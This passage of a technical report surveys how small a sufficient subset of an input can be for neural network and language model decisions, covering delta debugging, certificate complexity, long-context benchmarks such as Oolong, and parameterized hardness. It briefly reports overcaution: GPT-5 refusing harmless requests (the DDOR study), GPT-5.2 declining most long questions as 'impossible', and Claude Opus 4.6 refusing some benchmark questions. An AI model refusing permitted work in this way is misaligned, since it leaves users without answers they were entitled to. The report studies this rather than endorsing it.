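| OPT 125M | 16 | 141 | about 4% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 2 | 134 | 11% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 6 | 60 | 60% |
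| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 3 | 65 | about 56% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 4 | 102 | 32% |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 47 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 32 | 47% |

The medians cover only successful searches, so they probably understate the typical size. For Llama-3.2 1B, the search found no set for more than half of the predictions, so a median over all of them would not exist. Failed searches on the main model had usually added hundreds of components, 489 on average, without recovering the token. However, each size Oskin found is only an upper bound.

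The sets are not unique either. Oskin repeated the search on the main model from a random starting set. When both searches succeeded, the overlap between their results averaged 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a fifth of the pairs had no component in common.

Two components may be enough at the final position because all the earlier positions run normally and attention can read their results. The size of this set therefore does not show how many input tokens the prediction needs. The number of components also depends heavily on how they are counted. In the main model, 53 components accounted for 90% of the net push towards the predicted token. When Oskin ignored the direction of each push, as the usual count does, the number rose to 23,971, because most contributions cancel out.

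### The strongest closed models

No one seems to have published measurements of minimal context length, context attribution or internal sufficient sets for the strongest closed models of 2026. The evidence on closed models is indirect, and most of it concerns earlier releases.

*DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used delta debugging to shorten harmless requests that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini refused, while preserving the refusal. Short phrases were enough to trigger it, and finding one took about 12 to 18 calls to GPT-5 per request. Refusals may be unusually easy to preserve, since a single alarming phrase can cause one, and the requests averaged only about 8 to 18 words.

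Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SkillReducer*, shortened the descriptions that coding agents read when choosing "skills", which are files of instructions for particular jobs. They used delta debugging to delete clauses from each description as long as DeepSeek-R1 still picked the right skill from a list of similar ones. They then polished the wording and tested the descriptions in Claude Code, a closed system that runs a different model. The descriptions lost 48% of their tokens on average.

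Of the 600 skills, 64 did not start in Claude Code even with the original description. Among the other 536, the shortened description worked at once for 252, another 245 worked after the team restored up to three deleted clauses, and 39 needed the original. So a description that was enough for the first model failed at first in Claude Code 53% of the time. The rewording and differences between the simulated list and the real system may explain part of the failures, but the result suggests that subsets measured on an open model may not hold for a closed one.

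*CAVEWOMAN* (2026) shortened prompts to several closed models by a fixed amount, removing function words such as "the" and "of", and did not search for the smallest prompt. GPT-5.4 received about 15 fewer tokens per prompt but wrote 18 more in reply, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 13 more. Even this mild cut therefore changed the full text of the answers, whether or not it changed the final result. Requiring the same whole answer would give much larger subsets for these models than requiring only the same label.

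Some of the missing measurements require access that outsiders lack. ContextCite requires the probability that the model assigns to a fixed piece of text, which closed services generally do not report. Minimal context length requires the probabilities of the top two tokens and, in the original version, control over which earlier tokens the model can read. Oskin's search requires the model's weights and the ability to switch off individual components, so for a closed model only its developer could run it.

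Delta debugging needs none of this, because it only requires sending text and reading the reply. Alfageeh and colleagues could have run DD-FSM on a closed model, and they list proprietary models as an open question. Until someone tests closed models on a range of ordinary tasks, sizes for the strongest models have to be extrapolated from open models, which show no consistent trend. Larger models needed less of the prompt in DD-FSM and more in the rewriting experiment, while minimal context length hardly changed with model size.

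## Tasks whose answers depend on most of the input

For some tasks, no model that answers correctly can have a small sufficient subset under the region test. One example is deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Changing any single bit changes the right answer, so every bit has to stay fixed. This is a property of the task, so a larger network or better training cannot shrink the subset without introducing errors.

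### Certificates

Theoretical computer scientists studied this kind of subset long before anyone applied it to neural networks. *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity* (Buhrman and de Wolf, 2002) surveys functions that take n bits and return one bit. A certificate for an input x is a choice of values for some of its bits such that every input that agrees with x on those bits gives the same output. The certificate complexity C_x(f) is the size of the smallest certificate for the function f at x. It equals the size of the minimum region-sufficient subset when the region contains every possible input. Certificates depend only on a function's inputs and outputs, so two networks that compute the same function have the same certificates, even if they compute it differently.

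The function OR returns 1 if at least one bit is 1. On an input of all ones, fixing any single bit guarantees the output. On an input of all zeros, every bit has to stay fixed, because any free bit could become 1 and change the output.

The majority function of 101 bits returns 1 if at least 51 of them are 1. Suppose the input is all ones and 50 bits are fixed. The other 51 could all become 0 and reverse the output, so at least 51 bits must be fixed to guarantee it. Parity of n bits returns 1 if the number of ones is odd, and all n bits must be fixed on every input.

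A fixed replacement value can hide this dependence. For example, suppose that the task is parity, n is even, the input is all ones, and deleted bits are replaced with zeros. The original input and the all-zeros input both have an even number of ones, so the output is the same with no bits kept, and the empty set is baseline-sufficient. Greedy deletion would still return all n bits because deleting any single bit changes the output, as in the x1 = x2 example in the first section.

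The table gives the minimum sizes for an all-ones input. In the last column, fair coin flips fill the free bits and the output must stay the same at least 95% of the time.

| Function | Region test, all values | Baseline test, zeros | Probabilistic test, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR of 100 bits | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority of 101 bits | 51 | 51 | 16 |
| Parity of 100 bits | 100 | 0 | 100 |

For majority, fixing 16 bits that equal 1 is enough that setting the remaining bits at random rarely changes the output. For parity, leaving even one bit random reduces the chance of keeping the output to 50%.

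Buhrman and de Wolf also describe a lower bound called block sensitivity, which works like the verifier-based bound of Bassan and Katz but allows groups of any size. Block sensitivity is the largest number of non-overlapping groups of bits such that changing every bit in any one group flips the output. For majority on 101 bits with exactly 51 ones, each 1 forms its own group, so the bound is 51, which is exact. When all 101 bits are 1, a group needs at least 51 bits, so only one group fits and the bound is 1, although fixing the output still takes 51 bits.

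### Counts, totals, contracts and bugs

Everyday requests to language models resemble these functions. The table applies when a free passage can be replaced with any text that would be plausible there.

| Question and answer | What has to stay fixed |
|---|---|
| How many of these reviews are negative? | Every review |
| Which label is the most common? | More than half of the items |
| What is the total of this column? | Every number |
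| Does this contract contain a violation? Yes | One clause, or the few that conflict |
| Does this contract contain a violation? No | Every clause |
| Where is the bug that spans two files? | The few passages that clash |
| Is this code free of such bugs? Yes | All the code that could contain one |

Guaranteeing which label is most common requires fixing more than half of the items, however many labels there are. If half or fewer are fixed, the rest could all switch to one rival label and at least tie with the leader. Checking whether a total exceeds a threshold can require fewer items. If no entry in a column can be negative, a single entry of 1,200 proves that the column adds up to more than 1,000.

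Checking a contract for violations behaves like OR. One clause that breaks the rule proves a violation, but "no violation found" depends on every clause, because any clause left free might break the rule. The baseline test hides this dependence as well. A blank contract contains no violations, so a model that handles blank text sensibly would still answer "no violation found" with every clause removed.

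The evidence for a bug that spans files may be a function that returns a price in cents and a caller in another file that expects dollars. Those two passages are enough to prove the bug exists, even if someone had to read the whole repository to find them. Benchmarks often measure the work of finding the evidence, which differs from the amount of work needed to prove the answer.

In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) hid one matching sequence of five words in a list of about 128,000 tokens and asked models for either any match or all matches. Both questions have the same answer, but the second requires ruling out a match everywhere else. With high reasoning effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 93% on the "any match" question to 59% on the "all matches" question. With low effort, it fell from 91% to 20%. GPT-5.4 hardly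 changed, from 95% to 93%. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 87% to 99%, but only because it had refused to answer some of the "any match" questions.

### Benchmarks that need the whole text

Many long-context benchmarks test whether a model can find a fact in a sentence hidden in unrelated text. The model needs only that sentence to answer, however long the text is. The strongest models score near the maximum on RULER, a suite built mostly around such retrieval tasks, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026).

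*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark whose questions depend on most of the text. Its synthetic part lists hundreds or thousands of short items, such as text messages or news headlines, each with a date and a user ID. The questions ask how many items belong to a category, which category is the most common, or how the mix differs between users or changes over time. The text does not give the categories, so the model has to classify the items. Numerical answers score 0.75 to the power of the error, so an error of one scores 0.75 and an error of ten scores 0.06.

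| Model | Score at 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |

The items are easy to classify one at a time. Writing the correct category next to each item raised scores for four models by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, so most of the difficulty is in picking out and combining the relevant items. The second part of the benchmark has questions about dice rolls and spells in transcripts of people playing Dungeons & Dragons. Answering them requires dozens of scattered details but not every line.

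Newer models do better, especially when they can run programs. In *LongHarness Bench*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 synthetic Oolong questions at 128,000 tokens. It scored 64% when it read the text directly and 70% to 86% inside four agent programs, which let it search the text or process it in pieces. *LCM* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about 46 on its own for texts of 8,000 to 1 million tokens, falling below 20 at the longest lengths. Its average rose to 70.3 with the agent program Claude Code and to 74.8 with another, Volt.

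Some questions require comparing items with each other as well as reading through them. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) introduces a version of Oolong with questions about pairs of items. GPT-5 scored 44.0 on ordinary Oolong at 131,000 tokens but 0.1 on the pair version at a quarter of that length. When it could write code that called a language model on pieces of the text, its best scores were 58.0 and 76.0 respectively.

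Pham and colleagues' own tasks are more like checking a contract. In one, 700 memos contain 15 claims that contradict the rest, and no contradiction is visible within a single memo. For example, one memo says who teaches a course, another says when that person teaches, and a third says the course's teacher teaches at a different time. GPT-5.6 Sol found exactly those 15 claims in 44% of cases by reading the memos directly, and in 100% with an agent program that collected the facts in a table and checked them with a script. Another task asks for every pair of equivalent programs among 200, without giving the number of pairs. The best result was 52%.

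Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (*No More Free Lunch*, 2026) sort tasks by how the number of checks they require grows with the number of documents. Finding all contradictions among 100 documents can take 4,950 pairwise checks. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, separately on each of 22 tasks. As the input grew from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model's average score fell from 0.91 to 0.79 on tasks whose checks grow in proportion to the text, and from 0.85 to 0.51 on tasks whose checks grow faster.

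The number of checks differs from the size of a sufficient subset, which is at most n. For example, finding a hidden sentence and answering an Oolong question both count as proportional tasks in this scheme, although the first needs one passage and the second may need all of them.

### What a high score implies

A model that answered a question correctly for every possible version of a text would need exactly as many input features to keep its answer as the question requires. Benchmarks test far fewer versions, so a high score supports only a weaker conclusion.

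For some questions, a model can score well without using most of the text. Suppose 600 of 1,000 reviews are negative and the question is which label is more common. A random sample of 100 reviews gives the right answer about 98% of the time, although a region-sufficient subset for the correct answer must contain at least 501 reviews. Sampling works much less well for exact counts, because the estimate would usually be off by more than a few.

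Editing the text would give firmer evidence. Suppose a model correctly counts the negative reviews in a text, then counts correctly again after someone changes one review from negative to positive. Its answer has changed, so every region-sufficient subset must include that review. A model that passes this test for 90% of the reviews, edited one at a time, needs at least 90% of them. Oolong asks 25 questions about each text but doesn't make these edits, so its scores give no such bound. Gemini 3 Pro probably used most of the items in short texts, since it scored 90.9 at 8,000 tokens.

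Low scores reveal very little about how many items an answer depends on, since a wrong count may depend on every item or only a few. Many of the failures are also missing answers. On inputs of 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro ran out of output space on 45% of the synthetic questions, and GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of them, often calling the task impossible. If the length of the text triggers such a refusal, the model would still refuse after almost any change to the items, and the sufficient subset for the refusal could be empty.

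In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) stored long inputs as files and let agents running Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol read parts of them with command-line tools. Across seven benchmarks, accuracy ranged from 0.4 points below the full-input result to 40 points above it. On two benchmarks, the amount of text Opus processed hardly grew with document length. Belcak and colleagues conclude that these tasks need little information.

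That inference is sound if the agent only opened passages and ignored the rest. With its random choices held fixed, the passages it read would form a region-sufficient subset, since changing an unread passage could not affect the agent's behavior. But a search command scans the whole file, and a result of "no matches" depends on every line. RULER, one of the seven benchmarks, includes questions about the most frequent words in a text, which a short script can answer by counting every word. The model then receives only a few tokens of output, but its answer depends on the whole file. The seven benchmarks did not include Oolong, whose items are harder to classify with a simple script.

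### Reasoning steps as features

Current models often write out their reasoning before answering, and those steps become part of the input for the final answer. Suppose a model adds 1,000 numbers by writing a running total after each one. Each total depends directly on only the previous total and the current number, but the final total still depends on all 1,000 numbers.

The result depends heavily on whether the model's written reasoning steps count as features. If an experimenter keeps those steps and alters the first 999 numbers, the model may well repeat its old total, so those numbers look unnecessary. If the model has to write its reasoning again for each altered table, every number matters. To measure how much of the input a decision needs, experimenters should regenerate the steps and leave them out of the feature count n. Two 2026 studies have measured how many steps the final answer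 needs, which is a separate question.

Chowdhury and Manocha (2026), in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, greedily deleted reasoning steps as long as the answer stayed the same. On average, they could remove 46% of the steps. For GPT-5, the remaining core averaged 3.8 of 9.8 steps on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and 6.0 of 11.4 on harder competition problems from AIME 2024. The shortened reasoning gave the original answer in 86% of cases overall. Since the search accepts only deletions that preserve the answer, the other 14% probably reflect random variation between runs or a looser check during the search.

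Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, point out that a single step saying "The answer is 12" would be sufficient. They therefore removed steps that gave away the answer and kept only mathematics problems that the model usually failed without reasoning. They then cut each chain at the first point where it supported the right answer and deleted steps from the shortened chain. The remaining core had to lead to the right answer in at least four of five attempts, and the model had to assign it a fairly high probability as a continuation of the problem.

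For five open models, the cores averaged 18% to 31% of the shortened chain when steps were ranked by their influence inside the model, 22% to 33% when steps were deleted in random order, and 31% to 43% when Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked them from the text alone. As with pixels, the order of deletion affects the size of the core.

Both studies kept the whole original problem in the prompt, much as input reduction kept the whole paragraph, so their cores do not bound how much of the problem a model needs.

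Notes that an agent writes for itself raise the same issue. Belcak and colleagues also had a model replace its entire history with a short summary after every action. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 70.2% of tasks this way and 70.0% with the full history. Its longest context in a typical task fell from 32,000 tokens to 8,000. The next action could rely on a short summary, but that summary contained everything the agent had kept from earlier files and test results.

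## What the measured sizes mean for algorithms that search for small explanations

The most direct way to find a minimum sufficient subset is to test every single feature, then every pair, then every triple, until one passes. This avoids the main weakness of greedy deletion, which is that its result depends on the deletion order. The running time depends on the number of subsets of size k. For n features, that number is C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!), which grows roughly like n to the power k when k is small.

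### Two kinds of running time

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) × n^c, where f may grow very fast but the power c is the same for every k.

Suppose one algorithm takes 2^k × n² steps and another takes n^k. With k = 10 and n = 1,000, the first needs about a billion steps and the second needs 10^30. Doubling n multiplies the first algorithm's steps by four and the second's by 1,024.

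Fixed-parameter tractability helps in practice only if f(k) is manageable. At k = 51, 2^k is already about 2 × 10^15. For some problems, f grows much more slowly. Vertex Cover, which asks for k points in a network such that every link touches at least one of them, has a known algorithm with f(k) = 1.2738^k, or about 230,000 at k = 51. For other problems, the best known f is so large that the result is only of theoretical interest.

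### How many subsets there are

The table gives the number of candidates for several sizes, most of them taken or adapted from the experiments in earlier sections. The last column shows 2^k, an example of the factor that might replace this number in the running time of a fixed-parameter algorithm.

| Subset | Share of the input | Subsets of that size | 2^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 words | 10% | 190 | 4 |
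| 2 of 98 sentences | 2.0% | 4,753 | 4 |
| 6 of 49 patches | 12.2% | 1.4 × 10^7 | 64 |
| 3 of 1,024 pixels | 0.3% | 1.8 × 10^8 | 8 |
| 10 of 196 patches | 5.1% | 1.8 × 10^16 | 1,024 |
| 10 of 128,000 tokens | 0.008% | 3 × 10^44 | 1,024 |
| 26 of 1,024 pixels | 2.5% | 3 × 10^51 | 6.7 × 10^7 |
| 51 of 1,024 pixels | 5.0% | 6 × 10^86 | 2.3 × 10^15 |

Carter and colleagues' original CIFAR-10 search ran the model roughly 10,000 times a second. At that speed, testing every set of three pixels would take three to six hours, and testing every set of 10 patches out of 196 would take at least 33,000 years. ResNet18 needed 26 pixels on average, and testing every set of that size is far from feasible.

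A small fraction of the input need not mean a small k, the number of features kept. Ten of 196 patches and 51 of 1,024 pixels are both about 5% of the input, but there are about 10^70 times as many ways to choose the pixels. If the fraction stays at 5% as the number of input features n grows, the number of possible choices grows like 2^(0.29n), so doubling n roughly squares it. An algorithm whose running time is exponential in k is then exponential in n too.

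The 128,000-token row shows the opposite case, where k is small but n is huge. Trying every set of 10 tokens is infeasible, while 2^10 × n steps would be only about 131 million. A fixed-parameter algorithm would be most valuable for inputs like this. It is less promising for the sizes in the last two rows, the certified sets of 100 or more pixels, and the shortened prompts, which mostly kept hundreds of characters.

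### What coarser units change

Grouping features lowers n and often k as well. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 64 blocks of 4 by 4 pixels. If the 26 pixels lay close together, four blocks could hold them all, and testing all 635,376 choices of four blocks would take about a minute. If each pixel fell in a different block, the subset would need 26 blocks, or 41% of the image, and there would be 6 × 10^17 candidates. ResNet18's pixels looked scattered to people, so its subsets are probably closer to the second case.

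That calculation assumes that restoring the rest of each block won't overturn the decision. This is always true under the region test, but not under the baseline test. Under the baseline test, the extra pixels can also supply new evidence, so fewer blocks may be enough. The image models that Jiang and colleagues tested needed about six to nine patches out of 49, so an exhaustive search is feasible for a single photograph.

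Bassan and colleagues note that Anchors and SIS may also shrink the input substantially to make the search easier. The search then keeps or drops whole blocks of pixels, so it cannot show which pixels inside a block mattered, and a subset of few blocks may contain many pixels. Such a search could not reveal that a network can recognise an image from scattered dots.

Grouping features works better for text, where an algorithm can search over sentences instead of words. Suppose a document has 500 sentences of 20 words, and an answer depends on two words in each of three sentences. There are about 10^21 ways to choose six words from 10,000, but only 2 × 10^7 ways to choose three sentences from 500. A reader checking a contract probably wants to see whole sentences anyway. Finding out whether the model used the date or the name in a sentence would take a second search inside it, over far fewer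 words.

### Why a small k may not make the search fast

Theorists usually cannot prove outright that a problem has no fixed-parameter algorithm, so they show that it is at least as hard as other problems for which nobody has found one. They sort these problems into classes called W[1], W[2] and so on, each containing the one before. The standard example for W[1] is Clique, which asks whether a graph has k points that are all linked to each other. A standard example for W[2] is Hitting Set, which asks whether k items can include at least one member of every group in a list.

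A problem is W[2]-hard if a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would give one for every problem in W[2], including Hitting Set and Clique. Finding a small explanation is W[2]-hard because a simple network can encode Hitting Set.

Suppose a loan model approves applicants who meet every rule on a list, and an applicant meets a rule by having at least one of several yes-or-no features, such as a steady job, savings or a guarantor. For each rule, one ReLU unit computes max(0, 1 − the sum of the rule's features), which is 0 if the applicant has at least one of those features and 1 otherwise. The model approves if the units' outputs add up to less than 0.5.

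If an applicant has every feature and removed features are replaced with zeros, the model still approves exactly when the kept features include at least one from every rule. The minimum sufficient subset is therefore the smallest hitting set. Zero is the worst value any feature can take in this model, so the region test over all values gives the same subset. Finding this subset is therefore W[2]-hard under both tests, even for networks with one hidden layer.

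*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares types of model that take yes-or-no features. Under the region test, finding a minimum subset is easy for a linear classifier, NP-complete for decision trees and harder still for networks with several layers. Bassan and colleagues, discussed in the first section, extend this work to other kinds of input and to approximate answers.

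Ordyniak, Paesani and Szeider (2023), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Finding Concise Local Explanations*, asked which limits on the problem would make it fixed-parameter tractable. They describe the model by a table of labelled examples. A subset of features explains one example if no example with a different label matches it on all of those features. Each example with a different label therefore gives a group of features on which the two differ, and the subset must include at least one feature from every group. This is Hitting Set again, so a small explanation does not by itself make the problem fixed-parameter tractable.

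These results describe the worst case. Trained networks may be easier to search than a network built to encode Hitting Set, but designing an algorithm that relies on this would require some way to describe how they differ.

### When checking one subset is the hard part

The counts in the table measure only the search. The total running time also depends on how long it takes to check each candidate, which differs greatly among the three tests of sufficiency.

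The baseline test takes one run of the model. The probabilistic test can use random samples, and a thousand fillings estimate the share of unchanged decisions to within about three percentage points, regardless of k or n. But as with the shortened prompts, a long search lets some insufficient candidates pass by luck. If one in a million insufficient triples of pixels passed, a search over all 1.8 × 10^8 triples would return about 180 false results.

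For the region test, checking can be hard even at k = 0. Keeping no features over the full range of inputs means claiming that the network's label never changes. The difficulty is easiest to see with 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of yes-or-no variables meets every condition on a list. Each condition requires at least one of up to three stated values to hold, such as "x1 is true, or x4 is false, or x7 is true".

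A network can output 1 when an assignment meets every condition of a 3-SAT problem and 0 otherwise. It is easy to write down an input that breaks one condition, so that the network outputs 0. The empty set is region-sufficient for that input exactly when the network outputs 0 for every assignment, meaning the problem has no solution. A fast check at k = 0 would therefore solve 3-SAT and prove that P = NP.

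An algorithm with running time f(k) × n^c would take polynomial time at k = 0, since f(0) is a constant. Unless P = NP, no such algorithm exists for the region test on general networks, however small the explanations are. The loan model was a special case because the all-zeros input was always the worst.

A smaller region does not remove the problem. Bassan and colleagues point out that each query to a neural network verifier is NP-complete, which is why the certified searches earlier in the report ran into time limits. Even at one second per check, testing all triples of 1,024 pixels would take more than five years, while testing all 190 pairs of 20 words would take about three minutes.

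### Greedy deletion and other shortcuts

One pass of greedy deletion takes about n checks, whatever the size of the final subset. For 1,024 pixels, that is about 1,024 checks, even if the subset has 500 pixels. SIS takes about n²/2 model runs, also regardless of subset size. Both methods work even when explanations are large, but they may not find the smallest subset.

Under the region test, a greedy search can run faster when the subset it finds is small. Adding features never breaks sufficiency under this test, so the search can put the features in order and use binary search to find the shortest initial stretch that is sufficient. It keeps the last feature of that stretch and repeats the process on the features before it, with all kept features fixed. Each round adds one feature and takes about log₂ n checks, so finding a subset of k features among n takes about k × log₂ n checks.

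For 1,024 pixels and a subset of 26, the search takes about 260 checks instead of 1,024. The advantage disappears when the subset has about 100 pixels, or 10% of the image, and most of the certified sets were larger than that. The search still finds only a minimal set, which isn't necessarily the smallest one.

Another method finds a true minimum by branching. It starts with an empty set and uses the verifier to find a change that flips the decision. Any sufficient subset must include at least one of the changed features, so the algorithm tries adding each in turn and continues until a set passes or reaches size k. If the verifier can always find a flip that changes at most d features, the algorithm examines roughly d^k sets. With d = 2 and k = 10, that is about 2,000 sets, regardless of how many features the input has.

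This method is fast when single features or pairs can flip the decision. In the voting model with 20 features and 12 votes needed, a flip takes at least nine features and the minimum subset has 12, so d^k is 9^12, or about 2.8 × 10^11. Testing all of the model's roughly one million subsets would be much faster. Branching would probably also be slow for image networks at a small radius, since they seem to resemble the voting model.

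### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

W[2]-hardness does not rule out an algorithm that greatly reduces the exponent k in n^k. An algorithm with running time n^√k, for instance, would not show that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable, but with k = 25 it would take n^5 steps instead of n^25. Theorists write n^o(k) for any running time whose exponent grows more slowly than k. For decades, they ruled out such running times for Clique and related problems by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. ETH held that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables.

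The hypothesis is false. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in 2^O(n log log n / √log n) steps, up to a polynomial factor. The exponent grows more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another such algorithm, discovered by an internal Claude model. Both results have computer-checked proofs.

Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) lists results that depended on the hypothesis, including that no algorithm finds a clique of size k in f(k) × n^o(k) steps. Fortnow points out that these results could still be true even though the hypothesis is false. Their proofs no longer hold, but some may be provable from a different assumption.

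Hitting Set, the problem behind the loan model, already has a running-time lower bound. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, traces it to earlier work by Chen and colleagues. Assuming only that Clique has no fixed-parameter algorithm, they showed that no algorithm solves Hitting Set or Dominating Set in f(k) × n^o(k) steps, apart from a polynomial factor in the input's length. Theorists write this assumption as FPT ≠ W[1], where FPT is the class of fixed-parameter tractable problems. The bound applies only if the value of k at which each saving in the exponent begins is computable.

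Roughly, the argument breaks each choice into smaller ones. Suppose the task is to find three linked points among a million. Each point has a six-digit number, so choosing three points means choosing 18 digits. Hitting Set can express this with k = 18 and 180 items, one for each of the ten possible digits in each of the 18 positions. One group per position forces the solution to include a digit there, and further groups rule out pairs of points that are not linked.

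Trying every triple of points takes about 10^17 steps. An algorithm for Hitting Set that cut the exponent from 18 to 3 would need only about 180³, or six million, steps, plus the time to read the groups. If the saving kept growing with k, theorists could split the choices finely enough to get a fixed-parameter algorithm for Clique.

The loan model turns a Hitting Set problem into a search for an explanation with the same k and one feature per item, so the bound carries over. If FPT ≠ W[1], no algorithm for the baseline test on general networks can do fundamentally better than n to a power proportional to k. For Clique itself, theorists need an additional assumption to recover the old bound, and Molter describes one that Stefan Szeider proposed in October 2026.

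*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which the new algorithms do not contradict. Its bounds are slightly weaker. For example, if every rule in the loan model has exactly two features, finding the explanation is the same as Vertex Cover, which is fixed-parameter tractable. The ETH ruled out solving it in 2^o(k) steps, up to a polynomial factor. The Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out only exponents smaller than k by a fixed power, such as k^0.99.

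### How secure the remaining assumption is

Finding small explanations is W[2]-hard, and the proof does not assume the ETH. The practical meaning of this result depends on the assumption that W[2]-hard problems have no fixed-parameter algorithms, which follows from FPT ≠ W[1] because W[2] contains W[1]. The 2014 lecture slides *Lower bounds for parameterized problems* list the claim that Clique has no fixed-parameter algorithm as a basic hypothesis separate from the ETH, and call it the "Engineers' Hypothesis".

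The refutation did remove one argument for that hypothesis. *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability* explains that a fixed-parameter algorithm for Clique would imply a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT, which contradicted the ETH. Such an algorithm now exists, so this consequence no longer counts against FPT = W[1]. However, the new 3-SAT algorithms do not give a fixed-parameter algorithm for Clique.

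The class M[1] lies between FPT and W[1], and the claim that M[1] differs from FPT is equivalent to a version of the ETH. According to Molter, the refutation of the ETH also refutes this claim, while FPT ≠ W[1] remains open. Brunner and colleagues mention a faster algorithm for Clique by Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Or Zamir, from November 2026. It improves only a constant in the exponent on the k-by-k version of the problem.

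None of this makes searches for explanations faster today. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store. The algorithm also applies only to 3-SAT and its close variants, and Fortnow notes that translating other NP problems into 3-SAT can add so many variables that the speedup is lost. Translating a deep network would probably add variables for each neuron, so even a practical version of the algorithm might not help a verifier.
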